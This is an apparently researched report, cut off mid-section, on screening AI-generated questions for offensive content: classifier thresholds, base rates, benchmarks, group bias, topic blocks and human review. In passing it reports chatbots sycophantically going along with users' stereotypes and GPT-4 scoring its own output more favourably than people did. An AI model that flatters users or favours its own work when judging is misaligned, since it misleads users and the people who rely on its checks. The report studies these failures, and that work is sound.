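OpenAI's moderation service uses a classifier of this kind. The model dates from September 2024, which is old for this field, but OpenAI still offers it for free, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the service and warns that developers who rely on its scores may have to adjust their thresholds.

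For years the best-known dedicated classifier was Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It still runs in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

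Relying on Perspective is risky because someone else controls the score. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 did the reverse, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A developer who kept the same threshold would have been running a much more lenient filter without knowing it.

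Its definition of toxicity also suits engaging questions poorly, because a provocative question may make people stay and argue. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which toxic conversations on Twitter drew larger trees of replies, and removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

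Many other safeguards have also used Perspective. Developers have filtered training data with it, and its scores supplied labels for DExperts, the method that steers a model's choice of words. A team that uses the same classifier's scores to filter, steer and screen has fewer independent checks than it seems, because a kind of offensive question that the classifier scores too low can get past all three.

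### Written policies and general models

Some newer safety models take a written policy as input along with the text to be classified. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A newspaper could write a policy that defines a question as offensive if it presupposes a demeaning generalisation about a group, add a few examples, and later revise the wording without retraining the model. This is useful for screening stereotyped questions because few developers have thousands of labelled examples of them. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

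Some specialised safety models adapt less easily. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested two, Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4, on 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on a fixed list of harms. Even when given Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5% of posts from verified organisations, all of which the researchers had judged safe. The general model it was built from flagged 2.0% with the same policy.

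That general model belongs to the last group, ordinary language models that developers use as judges. These models do well with detailed instructions. When Majumdar and colleagues gave them only a short description of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the rate.

The wording of the instructions matters even in a simple yes-or-no check. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check 40,000 questions from Quora. The instructions were to mark a question as harmful if answering it would likely cause harm or violate content policies, and the model marked 1,864 (4.7%). This test suited the researchers, who needed questions that other models could answer. But it is the wrong test for a question generator, because a sexist question such as "Why are women such nervous drivers?" can have a harmless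 answer, for example that they aren't.

Developers can adjust the threshold for blocking a question if the classifier outputs a score rather than only "harmful" or "not harmful". *SafePyramid* (2026), for example, prompts safety models for a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) instead describes a middle label, "controversial", which a children's app could block and a debating site could allow.

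### Grading how bad a question is

A classifier's score usually measures its confidence that a question is offensive, not how offensive the question is, so a mild insult can score very high if it is clearly an insult. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by training a model to grade the severity of harmful text directly.

The scale has five levels, from 0 for safe to 4 for extreme risk, with rules for 11 topics, including hate and discrimination. The rules draw on seven considerations, such as whether a text targets one person or a whole group, whether it reports something or expresses an opinion, and whether it warns against harm or supports it. A level 4 text about an identity group promotes discrimination or glorifies violence against the group. Level 1 texts are often educational material, which would count as safe under many other policies.

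The test set contains 988 replies from language models to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies at each level that each of four models flagged as harmful.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

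All four models flagged far fewer of the milder replies. But Yin and colleagues found that, among the replies that really were harmful, the probability the models gave to "unsafe" rose only weakly with severity. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, that probability averaged more than 0.9 at every severity level. A developer who raises the threshold to let mild cases through may therefore let some severe ones through too.

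BingoGuard's separate severity grade works better for that purpose. Its average F1 score for assigning levels was 78.4 out of 100, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o given five examples. F1 combines how many cases of each level a system finds with how often it is right. A newspaper could use the grades to discard questions at level 3 or 4 and send those at level 2 to an editor. It would first need new rules for assigning levels, because the existing ones were written for chatbot replies, and a polite question with a sexist presupposition doesn't clearly match any level. Even for chatbot replies, human annotators agreed only moderately on the levels (0.53 out of 1, corrected for chance agreement).

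### How StreamingQA chose its thresholds

Few teams have explained how they chose a threshold for screening generated questions. Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account in their paper on *StreamingQA*, a dataset of about 146,000 questions on news articles. A language model wrote all but 8,758 of the questions, and the team screened them with Perspective.

The screening used six of the classifier's scores: identity attack, insult, threat, profanity, sexually explicit and severe toxicity. In an early check, these specific scores seemed to work better than the general toxicity score.

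For each score, the researchers divided the questions into bands 0.05 wide and started with the top band, 0.95 to 1. Two annotators read a sample of 50 questions from the band and judged how many were toxic. The researchers then removed the whole band and moved down to the next. They stopped when two bands in a row had fewer than 30% toxic questions, removing the upper band and keeping the lower.

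The rule of two bands makes sense because 50 questions is a small sample. If 35% of the questions in a band are toxic, a sample of 50 from that band will be less than 30% toxic about one time in five.

The annotators judged more than 5,500 examples in all. The final thresholds were 0.55 for severe toxicity, 0.65 for profanity, 0.75 for identity attack, 0.80 for insult, 0.85 for sexually explicit and 0.90 for threat. A single cut-off of 0.7, which Hartmann and colleagues say is common among researchers, would have been too high for severe toxicity and profanity and too low for the other four.

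The filter removed about 0.57% of the questions, and some of those were harmless. Under the stopping rule, for each score, more than 70% of the sampled questions in the last band removed were not toxic. Liška and colleagues list words and names that caused false positives, including "people", "shoot", "death", "abuse", "balls" in sports stories, the country name Niger and surnames that sound like insults. They were wary of removing too many questions because that could reduce the representation of groups such as Black, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people.

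The annotators defined identity attack more broadly than Perspective does. Their definition included questions that unnecessarily strengthen stereotypes of minorities, and questions whose implications might be stereotypes and would need fact-checking. That would cover many offensive presuppositions. However, they chose the thresholds by reading questions that Perspective had already scored highly, so a politely worded stereotype with a low score would have stayed in the dataset.

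After filtering, the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 questions and estimated that "0.5% of toxic questions remain". The wording is ambiguous. If it means that 0.5% of the remaining questions were toxic, the sum for every 100,000 original questions is:

removed = 0.57% × 100,000 = 570

remaining = 100,000 − 570 = 99,430

toxic and remaining = 0.5% × 99,430 ≈ 497

largest possible share caught = 570 / (570 + 497) ≈ 53%

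The filter caught 53% of the toxic questions only if all 570 questions it removed were toxic. If half of them were, it caught 285 of 782 toxic questions, or about 36%.

It seems unlikely that the phrase means only 0.5% of the original toxic questions survived the filter. At most about three toxic questions per 100,000 would then remain, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none and couldn't have produced the estimate.

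Even on the more likely reading, the estimate is based on only about five toxic questions, so the true share could plausibly be between 0.16% and 1.2%. The filter would have caught at most 78% of toxic questions at the low end of that range and at most 33% at the high end. Only a much larger sample could show whether it worked fairly well or quite badly.

Developers won't be able to repeat this exercise with Perspective after it closes, but reading questions one score band at a time works with any score. They could use a newer classifier today and repeat the exercise after each update.

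### Ten million questions

Researchers could take their time inspecting the StreamingQA dataset, but a popular app might write millions of questions a day, so even small error rates would produce many errors. Suppose an app writes 10 million questions, of which 0.1% are offensive, and its classifier blocks 90% of the offensive questions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Published | Total |
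|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |

The app publishes 1,000 offensive questions and blocks 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the 108,900 blocked questions are offensive, even though the classifier correctly passes 99% of harmless questions. Harmless questions outnumber offensive ones 999 to 1, so even the 1% blocked by mistake outnumber the offensive questions that the classifier catches.

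In general, the offensive share of blocked questions is

b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the base rate, c the share of offensive questions that the classifier blocks, and f the share of harmless questions that it blocks. With the same classifier and a base rate of 50%, 99% of blocked questions would be offensive. At a base rate of 1%, the figure is 48%, and at 0.01% it is under 1%. A test on an evenly balanced set of questions can therefore make a classifier look far more precise than it will be in an app.

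The same effect appears in real posts from Bluesky. Researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, and 31% to 55% of the flags from four leading general models on this random sample were correct. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% were unsafe, and 87% or 88% of the same models' flags were correct. Shieldstral's flags were correct 7% of the time on the random posts and 85% of the time on the moderated ones. Many of the unsafe posts were sexual or violent, so these percentages are weak evidence about sexist questions in particular.

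What a score means also depends on how common toxic text is. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to fit a collection that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.9 did mean a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection, or odds of nine to one. If only 0.1% of questions are toxic, the odds are 999 times lower, and the same score means a chance of only about 0.9%. In practice the scores weren't calibrated even that well, so a developer has to read questions near the threshold to find out what share are toxic.

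### Moving the threshold

By changing the threshold, the app's developer can reduce one kind of error but must accept more of the other. In the next table, the threshold of 0.5 gives the results above. The error rates at the other thresholds are invented but follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Offensive blocked | Harmless blocked | Offensive questions published | Harmless questions blocked |
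|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.05% | 5,000 | 4,995 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.3% | 2,500 | 29,970 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 4% | 300 | 399,600 |

Each further reduction in the threshold blocks more harmless questions for each extra offensive one it catches. The number is about 10 going from 0.9 to 0.7, about 47 from 0.7 to 0.5, and about 428 from 0.5 to 0.3. Of the four thresholds, 0.5 is best if the developer considers publishing one offensive question as bad as losing 100 harmless ones, and 0.3 is best if they consider it as bad as losing 1,000.

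A question generator can block content at a lower threshold than a social network, where wrongly deleting a post silences a person. The generator can usually replace a wrongly blocked question, and the loss doesn't matter unless the blocked questions mostly concern the same groups of people.

A second check can reduce both kinds of error. For some subjects, OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier with a low threshold and sends whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model. Suppose the app does this with a threshold of 0.3, and the second model confirms 95% of the offensive questions it receives and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The app then publishes 785 offensive questions instead of 1,000 and blocks 39,960 harmless ones instead of 99,900. This assumes the second model doesn't make too many of the same mistakes as the first.

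The second check is affordable because the slower model checks only about 409,000 questions. In the Bluesky tests, two commercial models cost between 1.2 and 1.6 cents per post with the full policy. At those prices, checking all 10 million questions would cost roughly $120,000 to $160,000, while checking only the flagged ones would cost about $5,000 to $6,500.

The slower model never receives the 300 offensive questions that the fast classifier missed. The slower model also adds a delay, which matters for a product like OPPO's assistant that has to respond in a fraction of a second. OpenAI sometimes avoids the delay by running the slower check in the background and stepping in if it finds a problem. But a user may read an offensive question under their family photo before the check catches it.

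## What screening misses and what it wrongly blocks

The error rates in the app example were averages. A real classifier catches some kinds of offensive question almost every time and others hardly at all, and its false positives tend to be questions about the same few groups of people. A developer who knows only the average can't tell which offensive questions it misses.

### Hate phrased as a question

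A good classifier can usually recognise an insult phrased as a question. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short texts in 29 tests, each covering one feature of hateful or harmless language. They chose the features by reviewing research and interviewing 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate. One test has 140 hateful questions, such as "Why is it that all [group] are repulsive?", each naming one of seven groups.

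Around the end of 2020 they tried the tests on Perspective, on a commercial filter called SiftNinja, and on two versions of an early language model, BERT, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets. The table gives the percentage of texts that each system classified correctly.

| Test | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dislike of a group | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
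| Hate phrased as a question | 80.7 | 75.0 | 99.3 | 9.3 |
| Implied insult | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective missed one of the 140 offensive questions. SiftNinja missed most of them because it labelled nearly everything harmless. All four classifiers did worse on implied insults than on questions, which suggests that the question form is not the main difficulty. A classifier can catch the published example from the word "repulsive" alone, but "Why are women such nervous drivers?" contains no comparable word.

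Error rates vary among newer models. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the open model Mistral misclassified about 25% of the hateful questions and 42% of the implied insults. Llama 3 misclassified fewer than 6% in either test, but flagged 94% of the texts that quote hate to condemn it. A filter like that would probably block a useful question such as "What would you say to someone who thinks girls can't code?"

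Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current models in September 2026. Each model's score, the average of its accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Only about 5% of the hateful texts are questions, so a model could score this well and still be weak on questions, though the results for Llama 3 make a serious weakness unlikely in a strong model.

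Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned, and found a weakness on sexism that the totals had hidden. Two of the four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

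The gaps shrank only slightly when the models were given a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, and chance could explain the change. The definition left out immigration status, and one model then stopped flagging 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. A developer who writes a policy for a classifier should therefore list every group the policy is meant to protect, then test the classifier by swapping the groups in otherwise identical questions.

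*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tests, including the one for questions, to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The models did worst on slang, and they also did poorly on implied hate and on replies that oppose hate. A model that screens well in English may not do so for an app that writes questions in other languages.

### Implied meaning

Recognising an implied insult requires inferring something the text leaves unsaid. Zhang and colleagues' detectors caught only about 11% of such insults. The researchers also had people write out the reasoning one step at a time. In one example, a colour-blind person hears "Oh, that would explain your wardrobe!" The listener first has to realise that "that" means the colour blindness, and some steps later concludes that the remark insults their clothes. The chains of reasoning averaged 4.84 steps, and about a fifth of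 the steps used general knowledge, such as the idea that adults don't play with dolls.

For "Which doctor does she work for?", the steps might go like this. The question implies that the woman works for a doctor and so isn't one herself. Nothing in the photo supports that. People often assume that women in hospitals are nurses or assistants, so the question probably relies on her sex.

Zhang and colleagues score a chain by multiplying the probabilities of its steps:

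P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(step n)

If a model assigns 90% probability to each of five reasoning steps showing why a remark is offensive, the whole chain scores only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A classifier with a higher threshold would let the remark through even though every step looked convincing. In one study, scoring chains improved detection in most tests, but people had supplied the steps and the background knowledge. Current models can write the steps themselves, but this takes extra time and computing.

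Commercial filters have also done badly on implied hate. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five moderation services in 2024. The table shows the results, in percentages, for ToxiGen, where the hate is mostly implied, and HateXplain, a collection of posts where it is mostly explicit.

| Service | Implied hate missed | Harmless text flagged (ToxiGen) | Explicit hate missed | Harmless text flagged (HateXplain) |
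|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9 | 7.2 | 20.0 | 44.2 |
| Google | 35.5 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 76.8 |
| Microsoft | 63.9 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 61.2 |
| OpenAI | 33.2 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 41.1 |
| Perspective | 75.4 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 42.3 |

The 33.2% miss rate reported for OpenAI is doubtful. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the published accuracy of 70.3% would mean that OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful ones. OpenAI has also replaced the model since the audit. Even so, every service missed a much larger share of the implied hate than of the explicit hate.

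Hartmann and colleagues measured how much each word affected the score and found that cheerful words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to the misses by making hateful texts seem more harmless. This could be a problem when screening engaging questions, because their makers want them to sound friendly.

There is less evidence on questions that presuppose a stereotype. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 chatbots on 200 such questions, written by GPT-4o. The imagined user then defended the stereotype over four more turns. GPT-4o gave an average of 1.23 acceptable replies before it first failed to challenge the stereotype, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 2.73. A small Qwen model averaged 0.72, so it failed on its first reply to at least 28% of the questions.

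A chatbot may recognise a stereotype but respond politely instead of objecting, so these results don't directly measure how well a model would work as a filter. The models are also old. But when Hong and colleagues told GPT-4o not to simply go along with the user, its average rose from 1.23 to 2.97. A developer could similarly have a classifier identify what a question assumes, instead of relying on a general instruction to find harm.

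Easy cases don't need extra reasoning. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) sort comments by what a checker needs to judge them. A small model handles comments with an obvious meaning. If the target is hidden, a large model explains the references first, and if the context is missing, a group of AI agents tries to infer it. The third method is the riskiest for a question generator because the inferred context may be wrong. The generator usually has the real context, the photo.

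### When the offence depends on the photo

A filter that reads only text must treat "Where did you get the costume?" the same way under every photo. If the question appears under 95 Halloween photos and five photos of wedding guests in traditional Nigerian dress, the filter can either pass all 100 questions, including five offensive ones, or block them all, including 95 harmless ones. More training can't improve on that, because only the photos distinguish the two cases.

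Zhang and colleagues describe Hateful Memes, a dataset built to test for this problem. It combines pictures and captions that can be harmless separately but offensive together. Programs that consider the picture and caption jointly do better than programs that assess each by itself. HateCheck contains no pictures, so even a perfect score on it would not show how a program would handle the costume question.

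One remedy is to give the checking model the photo as well as the question. OpenAI's free moderation service doesn't check images for hate and harassment, but a developer can use a general model that accepts pictures. This costs more, and the checking model may make the same mistake as the generator. If both classify a woman in a hospital corridor as a nurse, the checker will accept "Which doctor does she work for?" as a good fit for the photo.

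A cheaper option is to turn the context into text. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a language model writes background information about a post, which is then given to a conventional classifier. For the wedding photo, a note that the guests are wearing traditional Nigerian dress would give the classifier enough context, but describing them as "in costume" would make a wrong decision more likely.

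### Group names and dialect

Classifiers often block harmless text because it names a group. They are trained on collections in which some groups appear mainly as targets of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing ordinary names for minority groups were labeled as hate. A classifier can do well on such data by counting the name as evidence of hate.

Screening can rate a sentence as more hateful because of the group it names. In a test that changed only the group's name, sentences with "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher for hate than the same sentences about the majority group. With that increase, a harmless question that would otherwise score 0.3 would score 0.54, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. In the worst case, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people from the ToxiGen dataset, although only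 200 were hateful.

Newer models seem to have less of this problem. Wang and Song found that most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared when they compared sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. Much of the apparent bias came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which HateCheck includes only for some groups. A developer using an older or cheaper classifier can't assume the same improvement.

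Dialect can also raise a text's offensiveness score. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022), in *SafetyKit*, cite earlier research in which hate-speech models labelled tweets by African Americans offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) suggests that unfamiliar spelling does not fully explain the problem. Language models associated African American English with old racist stereotypes much more strongly than they did deliberately garbled text, even though the garbled text was harder for the models to process. The paper did not test filter scores. Dialect matters most for a question generator when the generator copies a user's style or quotes their post.

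Users of a question generator never see the questions it blocks, so they can't appeal a mistake as someone might after noticing that their post had disappeared from a social network. A gay couple might get "What a lovely day! Who took this photo?" under every wedding picture while other couples are asked how they met, and neither the couple nor the company would know why.

The company can keep the blocked questions and count how many harmless ones are about each group. It can then add harmless examples about the affected groups to the training data, as Röttger and colleagues suggest, or choose another classifier.

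### Disagreement between classifiers and between people

Screening tools often disagree about the same text. Dinan and colleagues compared three tools on 500 lines of dialogue. A list of banned words was usually right about the lines it flagged, nearly 94% of which were unsafe, but it found only 7% of all the unsafe lines. Perspective found 35%, and a classifier trained on conversations found 49%, with more false positives. When the researchers gave hostile messages to GPT-2, an early language model, 41% of its replies were flagged by at least one tool, but only 3% were flagged by all three.

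Those tools are now outdated, but newer ones also disagree with each other. Wang and Song cite a 2025 audit by Fasching and Lelkes in which they gave different labels to the same content, especially when it concerned certain groups. A developer can run several classifiers and block whatever any of them flags. This catches more offensive questions, but it also blocks every harmless question that any one classifier wrongly flags.

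People also disagree about what is offensive, and most tests leave out the cases they disagree about. Röttger and colleagues kept only texts on which at least four of five people agreed with the intended label, and they avoided humour because people couldn't agree on when it is hateful. Ng and colleagues required all three of their raters to agree. These rules make the right answers clear, but they also mean that classifiers are scored on unusually clear cases.

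Majority votes hide disagreement. If 30% of readers find a question insulting, a majority vote among three randomly chosen raters will label it harmless about 78% of the time. If the people who feel insulted are mostly the ones the question is about, the training labels will repeatedly contradict their judgment. Dinan and colleagues warn that majority labels can erase minority views.

A developer can keep the individual ratings, recruit more raters from the groups concerned, and train the classifier to predict how many people would object, which is more informative than a yes or no.

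### Models that judge their own questions

The model that writes the questions may not be a reliable check on them. Suwono and colleagues considered having GPT-4 judge whether its own questions were engaging, but it approved all ten, so they concluded that it might not be useful as a judge of its own output.

GPT-4 rated only ten questions, which is too few to support much of a conclusion, and it judged whether they were engaging, not whether they were offensive. All ten may have been engaging. The separate classifier that Suwono and colleagues trained rejected only about 5% of GPT-4's questions, so it would probably have accepted every question in a random set of ten more than half the time. GPT-4 also rated no questions from other writers, so the check can't show whether it favours its own.

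Suwono and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Dettmers and colleagues that GPT-4 scored its own output significantly higher than people did. But when GPT-4o judged every reply in Hong and colleagues' test of stereotyped questions, it scored its own replies lower than those of most of the newer models tested. It had to check specifically whether each reply challenged the stereotype, which may have left less room for favouritism.

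When a model checks its own questions for offence, failing to recognise a stereotype may be a bigger problem than favouritism. A model that misses the stereotype in "Which doctor does she work for?" when writing the question may miss it again when checking. If two checkers each miss 10% of offensive questions, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10% do when both miss the same questions.

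Wang and Song's results suggest that models from different companies fall in between. All four models misjudged the same 26 texts, 9.5 times as many as chance would predict. However, 24 of these were mostly personal insults, which the models labeled hateful and HateCheck doesn't because they don't target a protected group. The models overlapped less in the hateful sentences about women that they missed. One model missed hateful sentences in 30 patterns about women, while another missed only two such sentences, so the second would have caught most of what the first missed.

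A developer should probably use a different company's model as the judge and give it a specific test. None of these studies had a model screen its own questions for sexism or racism, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Redrafting until the filter accepts

If a system redrafts until the filter accepts, and each draft is independent, the share of offensive questions among those published is

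b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

where b is again the base rate, and c and f are the shares of offensive and harmless drafts that the filter blocks. If the app with 10 million questions replaces every blocked question this way, it publishes about 1,011 offensive questions instead of 1,000. Redrafting does little harm by itself in this case.

Screening changes the mix of offensive questions that users see. Suppose 100 offensive drafts consist of 50 crude insults and 50 polite stereotypes, and the filter catches 98% of the insults but only 10% of the stereotypes. One insult and 45 stereotypes survive. Because the filter didn't recognise these questions as offensive, the output will look clean if judged by the filter's own scores.

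Redrafting can do much more harm where the filter also blocks harmless questions about a group. Suppose 95 of 100 drafts for the photo of two grooms mention that the couple are gay men, and five ask where the bride is. A filter that reacts to the word "gay" might block 60% of the harmless drafts and none of the insulting ones. (One of the BERT models in HateCheck wrongly flagged 79% of neutral mentions of groups.) That leaves 38 harmless questions and five insulting ones, so the chance that the couple sees an insulting question rises from 5% to about 12%.

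Switching to a stock question after one or two redrafts limits the damage. Dinan and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of chatbot safeguards in which a ready-made reply, used whenever a classifier detected offence, worked best overall. If the filter keeps rejecting questions about one photo, either the generator is writing something offensive about it or the filter is reacting to the people in it. The filter has already accepted every published question, so the developer needs people to rate a sample of them to measure the result.

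### What a better classifier could fix

Better models and training data can reduce many of these errors. Current models do much better than those of 2020 on explicit hate and on neutral mentions of groups. The gap for women should also be fixable, since some models hardly have it. Implied meaning is harder to detect, but a model that reasons about presuppositions should catch many questions that older classifiers miss.

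Some apparent errors would remain even then. Hartmann and colleagues reread 1,086 hateful texts that the five services had missed. They disagreed with the hate label or were unsure for 19% to 30% of the texts, depending on the service. Not all of these are real disputes, because in some of the unsure cases they needed more context or couldn't explain the service's mistake. Still, a classifier trained to match every label in such a dataset would partly learn one set of raters' opinions.

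When a classifier makes mistakes because it lacks context, its input has to change. It needs the photo to judge the costume question, and questions from many users to detect that families of different races are asked different things.

Readers may also disagree about whether a question is offensive. Even if a classifier predicted quite accurately that 30% of them would find it insulting, whoever runs the system would still have to decide whether to publish it.

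## Human review, blocked topics and control of release

In October 2023 Microsoft Start, a news site and app that republished other outlets' articles, carried a Guardian story about a 21-year-old water polo coach who had died at a Sydney school. Microsoft's software automatically generated a poll and placed it beside the story. The question, as quoted by Boing Boing (2023), was "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" Readers could choose murder, accident or suicide.

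The poll wasn't sexist or racist, but it was plainly inappropriate. Many readers assumed that the Guardian had written it, and one wanted a reporter sacked, according to Slashdot. Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, complained to Microsoft's president, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback*. Bateson wanted Microsoft to take full responsibility in a note on the poll and to promise not to use experimental technology on or beside Guardian journalism without approval. The Guardian had already asked Microsoft not to do this.

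Microsoft removed the poll, switched off its generated polls on all news articles and began an investigation.

### Blocking a subject instead of a word

The poll contains no insult for a filter to catch. A word list could include "death", "murder" and "suicide", but it would then block a poll about who committed the murder in a television drama. It would also miss the question "What do you think happened to her?", which contains none of those words.

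A topic block checks the article instead of the question. If the article reports a recent death, the program writes no poll. The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, points out that if the story had been about an upcoming match, a poll on the likely result would have been harmless. A topic block would also prevent a cheerful question under photos of a funeral.

Topic blocks make mistakes too. A program may misidentify an article's subject, and a block on deaths also rules out asking readers for their favourite song by a singer who has just died. A publisher can usually accept that loss, because a news page works well without a poll. The bigger limitation is that a topic block covers only subjects somebody has thought of. It wouldn't stop "Which doctor does she work for?", because a hospital corridor isn't a sensitive subject.

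### What search engines withhold

Search engines have blocked whole subjects for years. One reason, according to Hazen and colleagues, is that when a filter removes bad suggestions, others move up to replace them, and these may be bad ones that the filter missed. Engineers can respond with an "N-strike rule": if the filter catches N or more bad suggestions near the top of a list, the search engine shows no suggestions at all. In 2020 neither Google nor Bing completed "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are".

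Such blocks have been uneven. Search Engine Land's *Google Disables Some Nationality-Based Search Suggestions* describes an early version that removed suggestions for "muslims" once a user typed "are". It did the same for Jews, Christians, Americans and African Americans, but not for some other groups. In 2019 a professor of digital cultures reported in The Conversation that Google no longer completed "Latinos are" but still completed "Latinas are". The professor thought Google typically switched off suggestions after journalists and scholars had pointed out racist ones, which would have left groups exposed if nobody had complained about the suggestions for them.

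An empty list of suggestions doesn't always mean that a company has blocked a topic. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Google suggested nothing for seven sexual-orientation groups, and Baidu left only two of those seven blank. But Baidu also had no suggestions for hipsters or boomers, probably because few people in China search for them.

Google's and Microsoft's published policies describe both automatic and manual controls. Google says it tries to prevent hateful, harassing and disparaging suggestions, among others. It also bars suggestions that accuse a person or group of serious wrongdoing without good evidence, and tries to prevent unconfirmed rumours after a news event. The rule on rumours addresses a problem similar to the one with Microsoft's poll. If a bad suggestion gets through, staff remove it and close variations. Google allows exceptions for historical, educational and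 artistic subjects, among others.

Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, is less specific about what Bing blocks. Microsoft promises "proactive and reactive" measures against harmful or offensive suggestions, some automatic and some manual. The policy covers search suggestions and suggested chat topics, and says Bing uses language generation to help predict what people want to ask. Neither policy makes clear whether a mild stereotype such as "Why are women such nervous drivers?" would count as hateful or offensive.

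A filter that checks only the words in a search needs exceptions, because it blocks legitimate searches. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "stupid girl jennifer nettles", which looks like an insult but refers to a song. They suggest checking such searches against a database of songs, books and businesses. Selective blocking can also distort the remaining suggestions. In their example, someone types the name of a divisive public figure followed by "is". The suggestions include "a liar" and "a moron" before filtering, and "awesome" and "king" afterwards. With the insults removed, the list looks like propaganda. Hazen and colleagues suggest removing both praise and insults and keeping neutral searches.

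Blocking every suggestion about a group avoids that distortion but also removes useful questions. Someone who wants to know why Muslims fast, or whether a law protects gay employees, gets no suggestions. The professor writing in The Conversation accepts switching off a feature as a short-term fix, but argues that over time it makes the internet less useful and welcoming for the people affected.

Both companies reply that users can still type whatever they like. That is a reasonable defence for a search box but not for a question generator. If a photo app refuses to write questions about sexual orientation, the two grooms get no question under their wedding picture and have no way to add one themselves. Plenty of questions designed to draw replies would suit their wedding, so a developer would do better to block situations where few would, such as a recent death or a crime, than to block groups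 of people.

### Reading every question

Someone who reads each question before publication can catch problems that nobody listed in advance. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) did this with political questions for people in Britain to debate. The researchers, mostly at DeepMind, wrote 152 sample questions. They then had a language model write new ones, showing it ten randomly chosen samples each time, until they had 3,500. They read them all and kept 2,922.

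They removed questions that made no sense, needed technical knowledge, were for other countries to decide, or were too narrow or too broad for a real debate. They also removed questions that proposed violence, assumed something false, or seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, particularly about groups defined by characteristics such as sex, race, religion or disability.

The rule on discriminatory views applies to the answers a question may draw as well as its wording. "Should employers ask women whether they plan to have children?" is polite and leaves both answers open, but it could easily draw sexist replies. The rule on false presuppositions would remove "Should we stop giving migrants free cars?", because no one gives migrants free cars.

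The review removed about 17% of the questions. Bakker and colleagues don't report how many were removed for each reason, so the number removed as offensive is unknown. Many may have been removed only because they were confusing.

The questions then went to 3,211 people in 746 groups, who wrote opinions and rated a model's attempts to reconcile those opinions. Participants could press a button to report offensive content. Pressing it ended the session on full pay, so they had no financial reason to stay quiet. They pressed it nine times, and each time they said it was a mistake. This is encouraging, but no group received unreviewed questions, so the study can't show how much the review contributed.

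### Cost and exposure

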